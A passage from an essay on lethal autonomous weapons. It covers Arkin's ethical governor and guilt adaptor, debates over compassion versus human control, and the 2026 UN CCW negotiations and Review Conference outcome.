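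4. **Proportionality.** The governor searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If no combination keeps that harm in proportion to the target's military importance, the robot holds fire.

In logical form, the robot may fire only if

I and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ) and P

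where I means that it has identified the target, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an order that requires the attack, and P means that the attack is proportionate. When the governor blocks an attack, it tells the robot's planning software and a human operator why.

Arkin's team built a prototype and tested it in a computer simulation. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The control software proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because the soldiers are close to a cemetery, which it classifies as a cultural landmark, and attacking targets near such landmarks is prohibited.

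The governor had no rule about mourning, although the result looks like respect for mourners. This prohibition would not have protected the same soldiers if they had held the funeral in an open field. The simulation also supplied the facts that a real robot would have to determine. Arkin and colleagues state that their design assumes targets are identified accurately, which was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. The test therefore shows that the governor can apply a rule to correct information, which is the easier part of the problem.

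They also built an "ethical adaptor", which raises a number called guilt when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted or when people criticise its conduct. As the number rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a set maximum it switches off all of them until people have reviewed the mission. In one simulation the robot predicted no civilian harm, then killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. Its guilt rose to 57.75 out of a maximum of 100:

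0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The two deaths count for 2, the number of deaths beyond what the robot expected counts for 50, and the building counts for 25. The multiplier of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. A more important mission has a lower multiplier, so the same deaths would produce less guilt. The team called the weights arbitrary placeholders and said that the robot feels nothing. The adaptor may stop a robot from repeating a fatal mistake, but it takes effect only after somebody has died.

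Arkin left the hardest problems open. Nobody had worked out how to turn treaties into rules a machine can apply in real time, how to build sensors that reliably tell fighters from civilians, or how to assign responsibility clearly when a robot kills. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he called his own work "baby-steps" and added the problem of recognising people wounded or surrendering.

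### Mercy as a written rule

The governor can permit an attack that mercy would prevent, as in Human Rights Watch's example of the child who points a gun at a robot. Suppose the robot recognises both the child and the gun. If the law allows soldiers to shoot the child, as Human Rights Watch accepted it might, no prohibition from the laws of war applies. Suppose also that the robot's orders require it to attack anyone who threatens it with a weapon, and that nobody else is nearby, so a single shot is proportionate. The attack then passes all four checks, and the robot shoots the child.

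The child would live if somebody had added a prohibition on shooting children, or had written orders that did not require attacking one. The governor would then block the shot every time, more reliably than a frightened soldier would hold his fire. But somebody has to think of the case in advance and want the child to live. Unlike a soldier, the governor cannot refuse an attack that the law permits and its orders require.

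Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion, because the laws already contain much of it. The protections for civilians, prisoners and the wounded are compassionate, but they don't cover the child with the gun. The team admitted that some people might see the lack of compassion itself as a serious deficit. They had found few usable models of the emotion and hoped to add it later.

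For *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), Lilia Moshkina and Arkin surveyed opinion online and collected 430 usable responses. Of these respondents, 59 percent thought sympathy would benefit a military robot, 49 percent chose guilt and only 11 percent chose anger. They also preferred human control. Averaged over six roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat, 85 percent accepted a human soldier, 73 percent a robot under a soldier's control and 51 percent an autonomous robot. When the question mentioned taking human life, the figures fell to 68, 56 and 33 percent. The respondents were volunteers, and more than half had experience in robotics research, so they do not represent the public.

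### What Arkin wants

In a debate in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Arkin (2015) rejected the common view that he is an advocate of killer robots. He said he did not favour lethal autonomous weapons, or lethal weapons of any sort, and hoped nobody would ever need them. But he assumed that wars would continue, and he found the present number of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

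Arkin would confine autonomous weapons to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He thinks they should fight alongside soldiers rather than replace them, and that people should be able to override them. He would use them in intense wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians, and keep them out of counterinsurgencies. This is a problem for his evidence, because the 2006 survey documents misconduct by troops in a counterinsurgency, the kind of war from which he would exclude the robots.

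Arkin supports a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until states agree on definitions and researchers find out whether the weapons can save civilians. He opposes a pre-emptive ban because it would end the research too early, but would not object to one if saving civilians this way proved impossible. The moratorium might be hard to distinguish from a ban, or hard to enforce, because research on a weapon that works in simulation soon becomes development. States did not wait for the definitions or the research. Heller, a professor of international law, reported in 2023 that armed forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode for attacks in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

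Arkin compares the robot with what soldiers actually do. He argues that if it broke the law less often than they do, there might even be a moral duty to use it. Wittes argues similarly against a ban, but Arkin accepts the burden of showing that the robot would do better before anyone deploys it.

### Whether removing rage removes atrocity

Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics of these weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never gets angry. He gives three answers to the argument from compassion.

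He answers that international humanitarian law never requires a soldier to spare an enemy fighter he may lawfully kill, so a machine breaks no law by lacking mercy. He also argues that the harm done by anger and stress far outweighs the good done by compassion. He points out that mercy can have bad results. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the German would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

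Heller adds that most modern war leaves little room for compassion. A bombardier at 25,000 feet and a crew firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away cannot look anyone in the eye. This argument is close to Grossman's own view, but it is less convincing for drone crews, who often see more than the moving smudges Heller describes.

To assess how much compassion helps, Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion cannot prevent a killing by someone who doesn't know the victim is a civilian, and a lack of anger would not prevent most of those deaths either. If the estimate is roughly right, Arkin's argument about better sensors matters more than his argument about fear and rage, but the sensor argument depends on solving the problem of identification, which he did not do.

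For deliberate killings, Heller cites a count of 20 conflicts in which people intentionally kill more than 1,000 civilians a year. He concludes that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. The count is good evidence that compassion often fails, but it doesn't measure how often compassion succeeds, and neither side has counted that. Heller also compares real soldiers with a machine that nobody had built, one that reliably recognises civilians and obeys the law. This is similar to a fault he finds in his opponents' comparison.

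Renic and Schwarz's objection, that people have carried out much mass killing coldly and systematically, also applies to Arkin. His own article supports it by listing twelve reasons why people kill civilians, taken from Hugo Slim, of which revenge is only one. Others include clearing a territory of an ethnic group, forcing a population to obey, gaining a strategic advantage, looting, and killing people who might later become fighters. A calm person can act on any of these. Arkin replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That may be true of the robot, but the people who give it orders can still think this way. Heller himself insists that an autonomous weapon does not decide anything and only carries out its operator's intentions.

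Heller answers that engineers could build the basic rules of war into the weapon so that no commander could order it to attack people it had identified as civilians. Arkin's 2009 book proposes such a safeguard, with a two-key permission for changing the rules. This could stop a rogue officer or a unit enraged by the death of a friend, but not a government that controls both keys or buys a weapon without these rules built in.

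Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 that leaders will go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers die. Heller calls this the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons, and thinks critics understate it, since weapons that spare civilians would remove another reason to hesitate. In the survey by Moshkina and Arkin, 69 percent of respondents expected robots to make wars easier to start. Heller still regards this as an objection to modern warfare in general, because most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

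## Meaningful human control in the United Nations weapons talks

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave the Human Rights Council a report on autonomous weapons that made much the same appeal to emotion as Human Rights Watch had. He argued that life-and-death decisions in war may call for compassion and intuition, which people sometimes have and robots never do. He asked each state to suspend work on the weapons until governments had agreed on rules.

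The demand that reached the United Nations talks was for human control, probably in part because a treaty can oblige an army to give somebody the information, time and power to stop an attack, but can't oblige a soldier to feel compassion.

### From compassion to control

Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in the same year. It started from two ideas that it expected most people to accept. A machine should not use force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer tells him to, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. The word "meaningful" was there to rule out the button-presser. In 2016 the group listed the main elements of such control:

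- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate;
- timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene;
- people who answer for the result.

None of these requires anyone to feel anything. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, likewise treats adequate understanding of a weapon's effects as a key part of control.

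The ICRC asked in a 2018 paper whether ethics provides a basis for human control. It separated objections based on the technology's current limits from objections that would remain however well it worked. The second group concerned human agency, moral responsibility and dignity, and the ICRC thought them most acute for weapons aimed at people. These objections depended much more on whether a person had made the decision than on what that person felt.

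The United States prefers to speak of human judgement rather than meaningful human control. A Department of Defense directive of 2012, reissued in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, since the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. People can also exercise judgement long before the attack. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Geneva talks, Israel's delegate says they may do so through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Under this approach, nobody has to supervise the weapon continuously.

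### Three ways to keep a person involved

The distance thesis is about a person's reluctance to kill, so its implications for human control depend on what the person in control sees and has to do.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What that person sees of the victim | What resistance could act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target on a screen | The approver | Anything from long video to a symbol on a map | Each killing, before it happens |
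| A person supervises and can veto | The weapon, unless the supervisor steps in | Perhaps a few seconds of images or data | Only the attacks he notices in time |
| A commander activates the weapon for a set area and time | The commander for the operation, the weapon for each target | Usually nothing, because the weapon has not yet found anyone | The decision to activate |

Requiring a person to approve each target leaves the most room for restraint. The attack can't proceed until that person approves it, so hesitation at least delays it. Whether the person hesitates may depend on what the screen shows and how fast they have to work. Someone who must judge 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each.

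Other factors in Grossman's formula could also make the approver less likely to refuse. If his superiors have told him to trust the software, its recommendation has some of the force of an order, and he can put some of the blame on it. The text that states agreed in September 2026 addresses part of this problem. It calls for measures against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The claim that a hurried approver will rarely refuse is still only a prediction from the thesis. Armies could test it by counting refusals under different conditions.

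When a supervisor has only a veto, the weapon fires unless he acts, so his hesitation doesn't spare the enemy as the hesitation of Grossman's reluctant soldier does. To save anyone, the supervisor has to notice the mistake, doubt the machine and act in time. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. This is also the easiest case for letting the machine proceed, because the target is a missile rather than a person. If the targets were people, a veto that had to be used within the same few seconds would give them almost no protection.

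A commander who activates a weapon for a set area and period has the least to respond to, because he acts before anyone is in view. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) traces the legal and ethical difficulties of autonomous weapons to a lack of knowledge about the target, time and place. The commander might still refuse to activate the weapon if he knows that families live nearby.

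Limits on the weapon could give the commander further chances to decide. Norway and Nigeria wanted the text to mention a limit on the number of attacks. Norway's delegate described the limit as a point after which somebody would have to authorise the weapon again. By then, the commander might know what the first attacks had done.

An army could therefore satisfy the law and name a responsible officer under any of the three arrangements without restoring much compassion. The best reply is that deliberation and responsibility matter even without feeling. Heyns made part of this argument in 2013, when he objected that delegating the decision to a machine removes a moment of deliberation. An approver who feels no pity can still notice that a supposed rifle is a crutch, or ask why the software chose a particular house. A court can also punish the approver. Panama's delegate argued in Geneva that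 states need human control to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the same talks that meaningful accountability is impossible without human control.

This reply does not depend on Grossman's thesis, which is an advantage given the problems with his evidence. But it justifies some arrangements more than others. The approver with two minutes per target bears responsibility but has hardly deliberated, and the commander may deliberate for days without considering the particular person who dies. Even a careful, accountable officer might lawfully approve shooting at the armed child in Human Rights Watch's example.

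### The argument over word order

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that a conference created a formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. The group began work in 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

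In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes this mandate. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it for more than two years.

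By December 2025, the draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law. At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgment".

The change moved the word "human" away from "control". Pakistan's delegate said that the new order could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". Norway was very sceptical, and said that even the old order was a major concession. The United Kingdom supported the change because armed forces control their weapons through wider systems of governance as well as through individuals. Israel thought that the old phrase could imply that somebody must control the weapon throughout its operation.

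Bangladesh came closest to expressing the worry behind the distance thesis. The new draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh's delegate warned that this must not make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". Nigeria raised a similar concern about nominal control. The ICRC was more permissive about distance than its 2018 paper might suggest. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

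Norway argued that a judgement made before activation is not always enough, because the law requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change. Israel disagreed, objecting to wording that might require a human determination for each use. Pakistan distinguished between taking care and having the ability to intervene, since a commander who takes every care before launching a weapon may still have no means of stopping it.

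The group adopted its report with the new word order. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by its operator. Aurel Sari analyses this passage in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description excludes attacks in which people determine the specific target and the timing. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explains that the specific target may also be a group, such as one enemy formation. The description applies if people pick only a class of targets and the weapon selects within it.

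Under the chair's explanation, the text would probably not cover a weapon if a person genuinely approves each target, while a weapon that a commander activates for an area is a central case of what it covers. Sari points out, however, that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that identify and attack a target may change from moment to moment, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

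The agreed measures include a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on target types, duration and area, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. But *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises press reports that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours and deleted a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Predictability and reliability were the first element on Article 36's list. The chair later said that the text still required people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, which preserves part of the idea.

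### What remained of the moral case

Few statements in the September debate resemble Heyns's appeal to compassion. Panama spoke of "a dangerous moral red line", and Pakistan mentioned the Martens Clause, the treaty provision on humanity and public conscience. But both countries, like Norway, argued mainly about law, responsibility and the practical ability to stop a weapon. The governments that wanted the loosest wording relied almost entirely on law. Israel said that human control was only one possible way to comply with international humanitarian law, not a rule of that law. Türkiye accepted the final text on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard.

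The draft's ethical language had been weakening for some time. Ray Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair's January 2026 revisions separated legal from ethical obligations. Israel proposed cutting a passage in the September draft that still asked for an assessment of "legal and ethical considerations". In the detailed summary by 日本時事新聞, the adopted elements do not mention ethics, compassion or dignity. They do state that responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine, which is the closest they come to the ICRC's concern with moral agency.

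The General Assembly gave ethics more attention, holding a separate session on the subject during its informal consultations in May 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows.

Losing this language matters most for mercy towards people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. If control exists only to secure legal compliance, a weapon that complies with the law fulfils the purpose of control. The ICRC still wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which would protect some of those whom soldiers might have spared out of mercy, but the September text contains no such prohibition.

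### The Review Conference of November 2026

The September report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the text incomplete but sufficient as a basis for negotiating a treaty. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

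Russia and the United States objected for different reasons. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said each state should choose what form that control takes. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, when used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. Arkin holds a similar view but would suspend deployment until researchers had shown that the weapons could reduce that danger.

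Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year, while a compromise proposal would have allowed until 2028. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the compromise was cut back on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases had been removed by half past three, and on 21 November the parties settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

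The final document, numbered CCW/CONF.VII/11, endorses the September elements and gives the expert group ten meeting days a year until it reports in 2028. The group must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The group has moved from listing elements to drafting an instrument, but any government that opposed a binding treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

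The General Assembly offers another route because it decides by majority. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could probably agree on stronger rules there, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the main opponents could stay out.
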